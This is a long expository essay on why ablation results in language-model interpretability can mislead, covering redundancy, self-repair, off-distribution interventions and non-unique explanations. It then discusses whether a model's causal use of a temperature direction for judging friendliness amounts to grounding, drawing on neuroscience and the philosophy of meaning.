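Feucht and colleagues ran the first two kinds of test on calendars and numbers. The subspaces overlapped most in similar layers, and swaps worked in both directions, as expected if the tasks share one mechanism for addition. Tehenan and colleagues tested only literal position, so their results can't show whether representations of time or number depend on it.

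A researcher could start with the directions that Gurnee and Tegmark found for places and dates, measure the angle between those for longitude and year, then remove each separately and test the model on both geography and history. If removing longitude didn't affect the model's knowledge of dates, that would be evidence against the idea that the model maps time onto space whenever it processes a date, but not against a stored mapping.

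## Why an ablation result can mislead about what a model uses

Suppose a researcher removes a model's direction for longitude, and the model dates historical events as accurately as before. The model may still normally use longitude to represent time. It may have the same information in a second place, or its later layers may have made up for the loss. The result would then be a false negative. In a false positive, removing something makes a model worse at a task even though the model doesn't normally use it for that task.

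Either error would favour the wrong account of metaphor, because the four-task design depends on whether removing temperature harms judgements of plain friendliness.

### Two sources for one judgement

The simplest cause of a false negative is redundancy. Suppose a model works out how friendly Ana is by taking the larger of two numbers:

friendliness = max(a, b)

The number a depends on the model's temperature scale, b depends directly on the kind things Ana did, and both are 1.

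| Removed | a | b | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removed the numbers one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. If the model took the smaller number instead, removing either one would lower friendliness from 1 to 0. The two losses would add up to 2, although friendliness was only 1 to begin with. The loss from removing a component therefore doesn't measure how much of the result that component contributes.

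Removing components together as well as separately shows how they combine:

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing a − loss from removing b

This is 1 when the model takes the larger number, −1 when it takes the smaller, and 0 when the two contributions simply add up.

Neuroscientists have used the same approach in mice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a brain area that prepares a movement while the animal waits to make it. When the experimenters silenced the area on one side of the brain, its activity recovered quickly once the silencing ended, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side could evidently maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

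A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, so researchers can rarely test them all. Asking the model harder questions may instead reveal the effect of removing a single component. For example, if the only sign of Ana's friendliness is that she held a door open, b might be just 0.3, so removing a would lower the result from 1 to 0.3.

### Later layers that compensate

In this example, removing a does not change b, but in real models, later parts can change in response to a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

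McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds, without further processing, to the logit of the model's most likely next word. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. But the total effects were smaller for most prompts and layers.

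The later layers were compensating for the ablated layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, this compensation restored about 70 per cent of what the ablation had removed. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how much later layers compensated. This model's developers hadn't used dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing this behaviour.

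A toy model in the paper shows why the form of compensation matters. Its output is y = x + f, where x is an early layer's contribution and f is a later layer's. Before ablation, x equals u.

| | x, f and y before ablation | x, f and y after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | u, −u, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Self-repair | u, 0, u | 0, u, u |

Ablating the early layer has zero total effect under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, this result correctly reflects that the output never depends on the early layer, because the later layer cancels whatever the early layer adds. Under self-repair, the result is misleading because the early layer normally supplies the entire output.

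Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They define it as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied so much between heads and between words that researchers could not apply a fixed correction. Sometimes the model did better with a head ablated.

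Some of this repair comes from a rescaling step. Before calculating its logits, a model divides the final activation by a number S that measures the activation's size. Ablating a head usually makes the activation smaller, so S falls to a new value S′, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale reduces the head's measured effect by more than a third, even though no other part of the model has compensated for the ablation.

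Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough guide. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. They found that on the words where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the final activation shrank in 91 per cent of cases after resample ablation, 99 per cent after mean ablation and all cases after zero ablation.

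Later layers also counteract earlier ones even without an ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2, many layers reversed part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean opposite directions.

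Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds to another by scaling a layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer instead pushed in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this may be a separate form of self-repair, and that a model never has a layer's contribution removed in normal use.

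The next layer's response also depends on the direction. If it responds to a push of size 1 by adding λ along the same direction, 1 + λ remains. Among the main directions of the earlier layer's contribution, λ was often near −1, which leaves almost nothing, or near 0.5, which leaves about 1.5. A probe could therefore find temperature in one layer just before the next layer deletes it. Ablating temperature there would have no effect, and the null result would be correct. This matters for the studies of metaphor, concreteness and calendar arithmetic because many of them used Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Patrawala and colleagues did most of their tests.

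One way to detect compensation is to hold later components at their pre-ablation values. But this measures only the direct effect on the output, and a temperature scale that feeds into a later judgement of friendliness may have almost no direct effect, because it doesn't directly favour any word. For the temperature experiment, researchers should also let the later layers run and examine them. If a probe can recover temperature a few layers after the removal, researchers need to remove it there too before interpreting a null result.

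Removing one fixed set of backup neurons is unlikely to stop a model from compensating for an ablation, because the neurons that compensate most vary from word to word. In one test by Rushing and Nanda, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of words.

### Information that linear removal leaves behind

Even when the rest of the model doesn't compensate for an ablation, the ablation may remove only part of the concept's representation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a linear probe finds the single most predictive direction, while the model may represent the concept in a subspace of several directions. Probes trained on different data may each find a different part of that subspace.

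Removing one direction can leave enough information to identify every value of a concept. Suppose a model represents the weekdays as points evenly spaced around a unit circle. If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero, the second is still 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78 for Monday to Sunday. All seven values differ, so later layers could still distinguish every day.

The same risk applies to numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J relies mostly on the circles in its representation of numbers when it adds. A researcher who removed only the line might see the model still add correctly and wrongly conclude that it doesn't use this representation.

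Removing several directions helps, but information in a nonlinear form can survive even LEACE. Researchers can check whether any has survived by training a small neural network on what remains after the removal. If the network can tell hot sentences from cold ones when neither were in its training data, the language model may be able to do so too. If it can't, a null result is more convincing, though a larger network might still succeed.

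### Activations the model never produces

False positives often arise because an ablation puts the model in a state that no text would produce. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks temperature and the second tracks kindness, and they always rise and fall together. The activation is (3, 3) for a friendly host and (1, 1) for an unfriendly one. The model answers "friendly" when this score is above 2:

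score = second − 2 × max(0, second − first)

Normally the two numbers are equal, so the score is the second number. After zero ablation of the first number, the friendly host's activation becomes (0, 3) and the score is 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, so the model calls the host unfriendly. Mean ablation gives (2, 3) and a score of 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, which is also wrong. Both 2 and 3 are within their normal ranges, but the model has never had them together. In normal use, the first number only keeps the last term at zero and doesn't help distinguish friendly hosts from unfriendly ones.

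*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates between activations almost inevitably creates new combinations. Suppose the normal activations for some concept fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. With enough swaps, some points will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

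They also found such shifts in practice when they added an average difference, rebuilt activations with a sparse autoencoder, or swapped subspaces with DAS. Each method produced activations that differed from normal ones by more than normal activations differ from each other.

Moving an activation outside its normal range is sometimes harmless, because later layers may be unaffected by the change or depend only on whether a number is positive. It can mislead when it activates a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network that classified class B examples as class A when they added the average difference between the two classes. In one case, this worked only because it activated a unit that no normal example activates. When they moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of activations from normal class A examples, the effect disappeared.

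This last step is less conclusive than they suggest. In their network, the nearest mixture is halfway between the two normal examples of class A, and the arithmetic shows that it doesn't count as class A either. The effect could therefore have disappeared because the unusual unit became inactive or because mixtures fail in this network.

Altering an activation can also change the answers to one set of questions but not another. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention made it output class A in some contexts and a third class in others, including contexts where it would not normally output the third class. Researchers who find no side effects have therefore ruled them out only for the kinds of questions they tested.

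To reduce the problem in DAS, Grant and colleagues penalise altered activations for being far from the average of normal activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task, the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and subspaces learned with it worked better on new classes. But even smaller shifts could still activate some dormant pathways.

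For a simple ablation, researchers can take the replacement value from a real sentence about an equally kind host. In the worked example, the first number would stay at 3 and the model would still answer correctly. But if temperature and kindness always vary together, researchers can't separate them this way and need sentences in which one varies without the other.

### Damage that looks specific

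Removing information from a model may also disrupt parts of the model that don't depend on that information. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing removes the region's own function and also disrupts circuits downstream.

A language model usually has no chance to recover from an ablation. Retraining part of the model, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, provides one, but the model may then learn a new way to do the task.

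Unrelated tasks, such as the fairness questions, can reveal general damage. They are less useful when an ablation harms only some tasks for reasons unrelated to their subject matter. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how this can happen in a system whose workings engineers already understand. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

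They disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45 |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44 |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and each game needs whichever operations its program uses, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call the finding grossly misleading and doubt that it would generalise to other games. Using the other games as controls would not reveal the mistake of treating a transistor as specific to one game, because the other games still work without it.

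The results could also include false negatives. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, so a transistor with no effect there might matter later.

Friendliness questions might similarly require an operation that fairness questions don't, such as keeping track of who did what for whom. Jonas and Kording suggest isolating one function, for example by making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. With a language model, researchers could test friendliness through yes-or-no questions, comparisons of two hosts and choices of adjective. They could also write fairness questions with the same grammar and number of people as the friendliness questions. If the ablation impairs answers about friendliness in every format and answers about fairness in none, an operation shared by the friendliness questions is a less likely explanation.

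The comparison between chips and brains has limits, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Brains have much more redundancy than chips, for example, and so do language models. But the chip should be easier to analyze, since it behaves predictably and researchers can observe and disable every part of it.

### Parts that carry or format information

A part can be necessary for a task without representing anything about it. For example, the microprocessor can't run any game without its clock, but the clock contains no information about the games. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few main patterns, one pattern closely followed the clock signal.

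Some attention heads, called name movers, copy a name from earlier in a sentence to the point where the model has to produce it. Ablating them can make a model worse at answering "Mary", but they don't represent Mary in particular, because they copy other names too.

Such heads could produce a convincing false positive in the temperature experiment. Suppose one head copies information about soup to the end of a temperature question and information about Ana to the end of a friendliness question. Removing it would harm both kinds of judgement, as we would expect if the model used a metaphorical mapping. If the fairness questions have a different structure and rely on another head, the model's answers to them would be unaffected, and the damage would look specific to temperature and friendliness.

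To rule this out, a researcher could swap the head's output between sentences on many subjects. A head that only carries information should transfer prices, colours and names as well as it transfers temperature. Other components may only format the answer. If a component helps the model produce the word "yes", removing it will lower accuracy when the model answers yes-or-no questions but not when it chooses between two hosts. Similarly, the feature in Llama 3.1 8B that was active on "coff" affected how the model wrote an answer, not whether it had the concept of a coffin.

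### Explanations that pass the same tests

Even a careful experiment may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether the usual criteria lead to a unique explanation of what a network does. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

Researchers found several explanations in every case they studied. Different circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, and the same circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match a network in causal tests, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the network.

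A single unit shows how incompatible interpretations can both work. This unit turns on only when both of its inputs are on.

| Inputs | Output | If "on" means yes | If "on" means no |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, on | On | Yes, yes gives yes | No, no gives no |
| On, off | Off | Yes, no gives no | No, yes gives yes |
| Off, on | Off | No, yes gives no | Yes, no gives yes |
| Off, off | Off | No, no gives no | Yes, yes gives yes |

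Suppose a unit is on only when both of its inputs are on. If "on" means yes, the unit computes "and", because its output is yes only when both inputs are yes. If "on" means no, it computes "or", because its output is yes when at least one input is yes. For example, if the inputs are whether Ana was polite and whether she was helpful, the first interpretation requires both for her to count as friendly, while the second requires only one. Switching the inputs on and off can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same on/off pattern.

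A researcher could settle the question by finding that the first input turns on for polite hosts. But deep inside a network, a unit's inputs come from other units whose meaning may be just as uncertain.

The same difficulty arises with metaphor. Suppose DAS finds one line along which a model represents both how hot a bath is and how friendly a host is, and swapping values along that line changes the model's output as expected in both domains. The results would be the same whether the line is a temperature scale that the model reuses for friendliness, a friendliness scale that it reuses for temperature, or a general scale for degree.

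Tests on other quantities, such as prices, or on earlier copies of the model might distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and an observer needs a magnet to tell them apart.

The networks that Méloux and colleagues studied are tiny, so their results do not show how many explanations would fit a typical finding about a language model. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which could rule out some explanations, but it also has many more parts, which could make others possible.

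### Two proposals for matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what quantity they want to know, and claim only what their experiment can establish about it. They use three levels from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Applied to the temperature direction, the questions are:

- Association: Do activations along the direction predict whether the model answers "friendly"?
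- Intervention: Does changing the activations change the answers, on average over a set of prompts?
- Counterfactual: For this particular prompt, would changing the activation have changed the answer?

Evidence at one causal level, such as association, doesn't support a claim at a higher one, such as intervention. Probes measure only whether a model's activations are associated with a concept, while ablation, patching and steering measure the effect of changing those activations.

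Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally. The wording of about half the claims could suggest a stronger conclusion than the evidence supported. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so they call these cases potential mismatches, not errors.

They place claims that a component is necessary at the counterfactual level, which they consider very difficult to reach. This seems too pessimistic for a single ablation, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt without the component and compare the logits. As McGrath and colleagues note, researchers know a network's causal structure completely, down to individual parameters.

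Deciding what to hold fixed is the harder problem, and Joshi and colleagues also say that a claim of necessity must specify this. In Rushing and Nanda's example, removing the head causes a drop of 0.5 if the rest of the model keeps its old values and 0.2 if the rest of the model can respond to the removal. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects.

Hu and colleagues base their proposal on the history of neuroscience, where researchers moved from studying neurons that responded to faces to studying patterns across many neurons. They recommend treating the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers should then test whether the model uses the information in that unit, what operation the unit performs and how it works with other parts. Finally, they should check what stays the same across tasks or training runs and change the unit if necessary,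 though every step depends on the choice of measurement.

On this view, an ablation can show that a component matters causally without showing what it does. To find out, researchers need to state what they think it does and predict which later quantities will change. If the temperature direction works as a scale for friendliness, for example, moving an activation slightly towards cold should make Ana seem slightly less friendly, and moving it further should make her seem less friendly still. If moving the activation simply damaged the model, there would be no reason to expect an orderly change in that direction.

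Joshi and colleagues present their framework as unified, but Hu and colleagues call it a "localized" practice and say that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from results. Both groups agree that an ablation alone doesn't identify a mechanism. To identify one, Joshi and colleagues look for mathematical conditions under which the data allow only one explanation, apart from unimportant differences, while Hu and colleagues rely on a series of experiments that can revise earlier conclusions.

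The mathematical approach shows that no method can separate two properties, such as temperature and friendliness, if they always change together in the data. The experimental approach is more useful for deciding what to do next, such as testing whether the effect spreads to later layers as a mapping predicts. Researchers could use both by first writing sentences in which temperature and friendliness vary independently, then making predictions about the component's role.

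### What an effect, no effect and a dissociation support

Suppose removing the temperature direction lowers accuracy on plain friendliness by 12 points, while control removals that change the activations by the same amount lower it by 2. The researcher can conclude that, on questions like those tested, removing this direction harms friendliness judgements more than a typical change of the same size. To conclude that the model normally uses the direction, the researcher also needs evidence that the altered activations stayed close to their normal range, and that swapping in colder values makes the model judge hosts as less friendly. Calling it a "temperature" direction is justified only if kindness and other properties don't also vary along it.

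If accuracy doesn't fall, the model can make these judgements without the direction, at least on the questions tested. It might still use temperature to judge friendliness when the direction is intact. The case that it doesn't is stronger if the removal harmed judgements of literal temperature, if temperature doesn't reappear in later layers, and if removing likely backups also has no effect. The test must also be precise enough to detect a small loss. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the margin of error on a single score is about 3 points either way, so a researcher could easily miss a loss of 1 point.

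If removing a direction harms the model's judgements of literal temperature but not of friendliness, the two judgements depend on the direction to different degrees in these conditions, but both may still use it. Suppose the model judges heat by *a*, the signal along the removed direction, and friendliness by max(*a*, *b*), where *b* is another signal. Removing *a* can then harm only the judgement of heat, because *b* can still support the judgement of friendliness, even though *a* normally contributes to both.

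A double dissociation is stronger evidence that each judgement depends on something the other doesn't, but it doesn't show what that something represents. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, disabling each one separately produces a double dissociation, even though neither transistor represents a game.

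## Whether causal use of sensory structure amounts to grounding

Suppose researchers guard against these errors and show that a language model needs its temperature direction to judge whether a host is friendly. This would not by itself show that the model grounds friendliness in warmth, because an ablation measures a change in output, while grounding concerns what a concept means and how that meaning connects to experience. Psychologists have debated the same issue in people, mostly over words for actions.

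### Motor areas and action words

When people process words such as "chew", "grasp" and "kick", brain scans show activity close to the areas that control the face, arm and leg. Strong versions of grounded cognition treat this activity as part of understanding the word. Mahon and Caramazza (2008), in *A Critical Look at the Embodied Cognition Hypothesis and a New Proposal*, argue that activity may instead spread to the motor areas from the regions that handle meaning. One stage of processing can begin before the previous one finishes. For example, the sounds of a word can become active before a speaker has settled on that word. Similarly, seeing and naming a hammer might automatically activate the hand area without that area contributing to the meaning of "hammer".

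A language model could work the same way. Its temperature direction might become active when it processes a sentence about Ana carrying a guest's bags, because people often write about heat and kindness together. But its later layers might not use that direction, in which case ablating it wouldn't change the model's output. In people, the closest equivalents of ablation are brain stimulation and brain damage.

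*The Body of Evidence* describes an experiment in which Pulvermüller and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which alters activity in a small area of the brain with a magnetic pulse. They stimulated the hand or leg area 150 milliseconds after a word appeared, while participants decided whether it was a real word. People responded faster to arm words after stimulation of the hand area and to leg words after stimulation of the leg area, so the motor areas can evidently affect word recognition. But *Homuncular mirrors* points out that a faster response only shows that motor activity can help, which doesn't establish that understanding depends on it. The experiment is closer to steering a language model than to ablating part of it.

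*The Story So Far* describes another experiment, which stimulated an area of the left temporal lobe that processes concepts and lies well away from the motor areas. The stimulation disrupted the processing of action verbs more than nouns and reduced activity in the motor cortex. Mahon and Caramazza would expect this result if activity spreads from conceptual areas to motor areas. But the motor cortex could still use the activity it receives and send information back.

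### Patients with damage to motor areas

Argiris, Budai and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosurgical lesions to sensorimotor cortex do not impair action verb processing*, tested whether processing action verbs requires the brain areas that control movement and bodily sensation. They studied 20 patients with tumours in or near these areas, a week before surgery, and compared them with 20 healthy people. In one task, patients saw a rotated picture of a hand and decided whether it was a left or a right hand, which people seem to do by imagining their own hand turning. Nine of the 19 patients who took this test scored below the normal range.

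The same patients did well with verbs. In one test, they saw a word such as "writing" and chose whether "typing" or "stirring" was closer in meaning. Only one patient scored below the normal range, and only two scored slightly below it when naming actions in pictures. The patient who failed the matching test also had some difficulty naming objects, so that patient's problem was not specific to actions. The poor scores on the hand task show that the tumours affected the motor system, much as less accurate judgements of literal temperature would show that an ablation had worked.

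However, the tumours disturbed the motor areas without destroying them. When patients with tumours on the left moved their hands, the right side of the brain was also more active than in healthy people, which may be compensation. The verb tests measured accuracy, so they could have missed a delay. An earlier study by Tomasino and colleagues found that patients were slower to imagine an action if their lesion affected the body part used for that action. The results of Argiris and colleagues are good evidence that people can understand action verbs with a damaged motor cortex, but weaker evidence that a healthy motor cortex contributes nothing.

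Dreyer, Frey and colleagues (2015) studied two patients with small lesions and reached the opposite conclusion in *Is the Motor System Necessary for Processing Action and Abstract Emotion Words?*. The patients saw real and invented words and had to decide quickly which were real. The nouns included 40 each for tools, food, animals and abstract emotional concepts, with the four groups matched for length, frequency and similarity to other words. A man with a lesion 18 millimetres across, next to the hand area, had difficulty recognising tool words. A woman with a tumour in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, had difficulty mainly with abstract emotional words.

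General slowness can't easily explain why the two patients struggled with different words. The woman's result is also rare evidence that damage to a motor area can affect how people process abstract words. But people can often recognise a string of letters as a word without thinking much about its meaning. The woman had also had chemotherapy, radiotherapy and an earlier operation, any of which could have affected brain areas beyond the supplementary motor area. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that two cases can show such deficits occur but can't support a general rule.

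The two studies are compatible if motor areas help with some words in some tasks but aren't essential. *The experiential basis of concepts* describes an influential review that took this position, known as weak embodiment, partly because patients with damaged motor areas can still understand action verbs and metaphors about bodily movement. Buccino and Colagè (2022), in *Grounding abstract concepts and beliefs into experience*, favour a stronger role for the motor system. They consider it a cause of understanding concrete language but say its role in abstract language is less clear.

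Better experiments might not end the disagreement. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, Barsalou describes Mahon's view that concepts have an amodal format but interact with sensory and motor systems when necessary. Mahon thinks the mind needs "something like a clutch", so that thought can also proceed without those systems. On this view, damage to a motor area could impair thinking even though the area contains no part of the concept. Similarly, if ablating a model's temperature direction impaired its use of a concept, the direction could be part of that concept or could only interact with it.

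### When an internal state represents something

To choose between these interpretations, researchers need to know what makes an internal state a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes that a language model's internal state represents a property if the state carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

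Probes test whether the state carries information, and ablation tests whether the model uses it. The condition about misrepresentation excludes things that carry information but can't be wrong. For example, the number of rings in a tree's trunk indicates its age. If a bad year leaves no ring, someone who counts the rings will get the age wrong, but the tree has not made a mistake.

Ablation doesn't test for misrepresentation, because it removes the model's information about temperature rather than replacing it with false information. Swapping comes closer, since a researcher can insert a cold value while the model reads about soup straight from the stove. If the model then answers that the soup won't steam, burn anyone's tongue or melt butter, the state is functioning as a false representation of the soup's temperature.

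It may still be unclear what the model's internal state represents. Suppose a model reads, "The soup had been on the stove since morning, but nobody had lit the gas." Its activation moves towards hot along the temperature direction, and it answers that the soup is hot. The state is wrong if it represents the soup's temperature, but right if it represents the presence of words like "stove" and "gas", in which case the later layers have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The activations and the answer are the same either way, so we need an account of what gives the state its content to say which description is correct.

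### Contact with the world

Harnad argued that symbols need a connection to something other than symbols, such as what a system takes in through its senses. Otherwise, explaining one symbol only leads to more symbols, in what Banks and Connell call a closed system. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply a similar argument to language models. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts to reply in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks in defence, the octopus can't work out an answer, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

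On this view, the ablation result doesn't matter much for a text-only model. Its temperature direction would come from words about heat, so using it to judge friendliness would only connect words to more words. The same use might count as grounding in a model trained with images or other sensory data, even if the ablation gave the same result.

Current models can give sensible advice about bears, but this is a limited reply to Bender and Koller's octopus argument. The models have read many accounts of bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages, and Bender and Koller doubt that producing the right words is enough for understanding. A stronger reply is that people also learn a good deal from words alone, for example about quarks, which hardly anyone has observed, and justice, which nobody can point to. Pulvermüller (2018), in *The case of CAUSE*, even gives words a role in forming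 an abstract concept, proposing that the word "cause" links actions that share only some of their features.

Harnad could answer that people learn abstract concepts through other words that they have already connected with experience. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* (Reinboth and Farkaš, 2022) describes human learning this way, with a direct route through action, perception, bodily sensation and emotion and an indirect route mainly through language. A text-only model has only the indirect route, so the question is whether its concepts can be grounded in other people's experience.

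### An indirect connection through text

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model can connect with the world without senses of its own. People write "tepid" about things that are tepid, so patterns in text carry information about temperature. They also require that an internal state have the function of tracking something in the world, which it gets from how the model learned. If people reward a model for true answers during training, a state may persist because it tracks how hot things are.

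This would explain why the model's state is wrong about the unlit stove. If training kept the state because it tracked temperature, then tracking temperature is its function, and here it has failed. An ablation would be relevant but not sufficient to establish that function, since it shows what the state does now and not why training kept it.

However, training may reward something other than truth. A model trained to predict text does better if it tracks what people write, including their mistakes. Many people have written the false claim that we lose most of our body heat through our heads, so training rewards a model for predicting that claim where it usually appears. Human raters may also reward answers that merely sound right. Whether a particular state has the function of tracking the world therefore depends on details of training that researchers rarely know.

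### A role among other concepts

The last position, that a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts, suits abstract concepts well. Suppose someone concludes that a hearing was unfair because the judge listened to only one side, expects the loser to appeal, and can say what would put things right. It is hard to name anything about fairness that this person is missing. They can't be missing contact with a perceivable object, because fairness has no such object.

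Ablations bear most directly on meaning under this view. If ablating the model's representation of temperature stops it from concluding that Ana is friendly, then the relation between temperature and friendliness was part of how "friendly" functioned in the model. Drawing this conclusion doesn't require showing that the model has ever been in contact with heat.

One pattern of relations can fit many different things. If we know only that a is less than b, b less than c, and c less than d, the letters could stand for four temperatures, four weights or four prices. More relations rule out some of these, but only by bringing in other symbols. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) gives a similar example. A program could match the word "cat" to an item in a mathematical structure and interpret every sentence exactly as its designer intended, and this would still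 not settle how the word relates to actual cats.

### Holism and sparse autoencoder features

If concepts get their meaning from their relations to one another, then the meaning of one word depends on many others, a view philosophers call holism. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models are built as if holism were true. On this view, the meaning of "warm" in a model depends on which words are close to it in activation space, not on its position there. Two models with different numbers of dimensions could represent the same meaning, provided that "warm" has the same neighbours in both. This is a reply to Fodor and Lepore, who objected that holists have no sound way to compare the meanings of words.

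Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features suggest a rival account, in which "king" may have its meaning because its activation combines features for being male, royal and a leader, each to some degree. The meanings of words would then be made of simpler meanings, and ablating a "warmth" feature might remove part of what "friendly" means.

Grindrod answers that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make those features parts of its meaning. Someone could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and rebuild many words from strips that look alike, but the strips would have no meaning.

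He then looks at what the features respond to. When a small model read "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, only four features contributed noticeably. One responded to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and the fourth to verbs involving the body. The feature for "grow" accounts for much of the word's meaning, so the list hardly breaks that meaning down.

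Larger SAEs may make this worse, because they are trained to use few features at a time. An SAE may learn a feature for women's names other than Lily, or replace separate features for "blue" and "square" with one for blue squares. Grindrod concludes that features are not more basic than words and belong beside them in the same network of meanings.

That conclusion requires the features to be countable. There is always another direction between any two in activation space, and it is hard to see how infinitely many features could form a network. Grindrod relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. Researchers could test this by steering a model to positions in between. Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments partly support him, since the model treated the circle more like seven separate states than a continuous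 path. But friendliness comes in degrees, and Grindrod allows that words like "tall" may be exceptions. His argument also covers only the features that SAEs currently find, so a better method might still reveal simpler parts.

Ablations are harder to interpret if holism is true and every concept depends on many others. Removing temperature should then affect friendliness a little even without a special link between them. To show that temperature matters to friendliness in particular, a researcher would have to compare this effect with the effect of removing other concepts equally close to friendliness. Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether the ablation removed part of the meaning of "friendly" or broke one of its relations to other concepts.

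### Auditing a claim about grounding

Quigley and Maynard leave open which theory of meaning is right. They ask researchers to state the standard they are using, then report how a system performs against it on several separate checks. The table applies these checks to the claim that a model grounds friendliness in temperature.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the model learn the mechanism itself, or did a researcher supply it? |
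| Preservation | Does it interpret single words such as "friendly" correctly? |
| Correlational faithfulness | Does it interpret phrases such as "friendly host" correctly? |
| Etiological faithfulness | Does the temperature direction help it succeed now, and did training keep the direction for that reason? |
| Robustness | Do its interpretations survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a spelling mistake? |
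| Compositionality | Does it combine words by the expected rule, including in new combinations? |

The check on authenticity affects much of the evidence about language models. A probe that reads temperature from activations is the researcher's tool, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model itself interprets those activations as temperature.

Ablation is part of the check on etiological faithfulness. In this check, researchers measure how much the mechanism raises the probability of success on examples where accidental cues vary independently of the right answer.

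Quigley and Maynard tried the audit on a small network that learned to move to places on a map. It took commands such as RED WEST, which meant to go to the red landmark and then one step west. The network carried out seven of the eight possible commands. When they disabled its processing of the direction word, it carried out none, so the effect was 7/8 − 0 = 0.875.

The network failed on RED WEST, a combination that was not in its training data. It missed the target by 0.58, and the limit for success was 0.5. Adding its separate interpretations of RED and WEST would have brought it within that limit, so each interpretation was accurate enough and the error came from how the network combined them.

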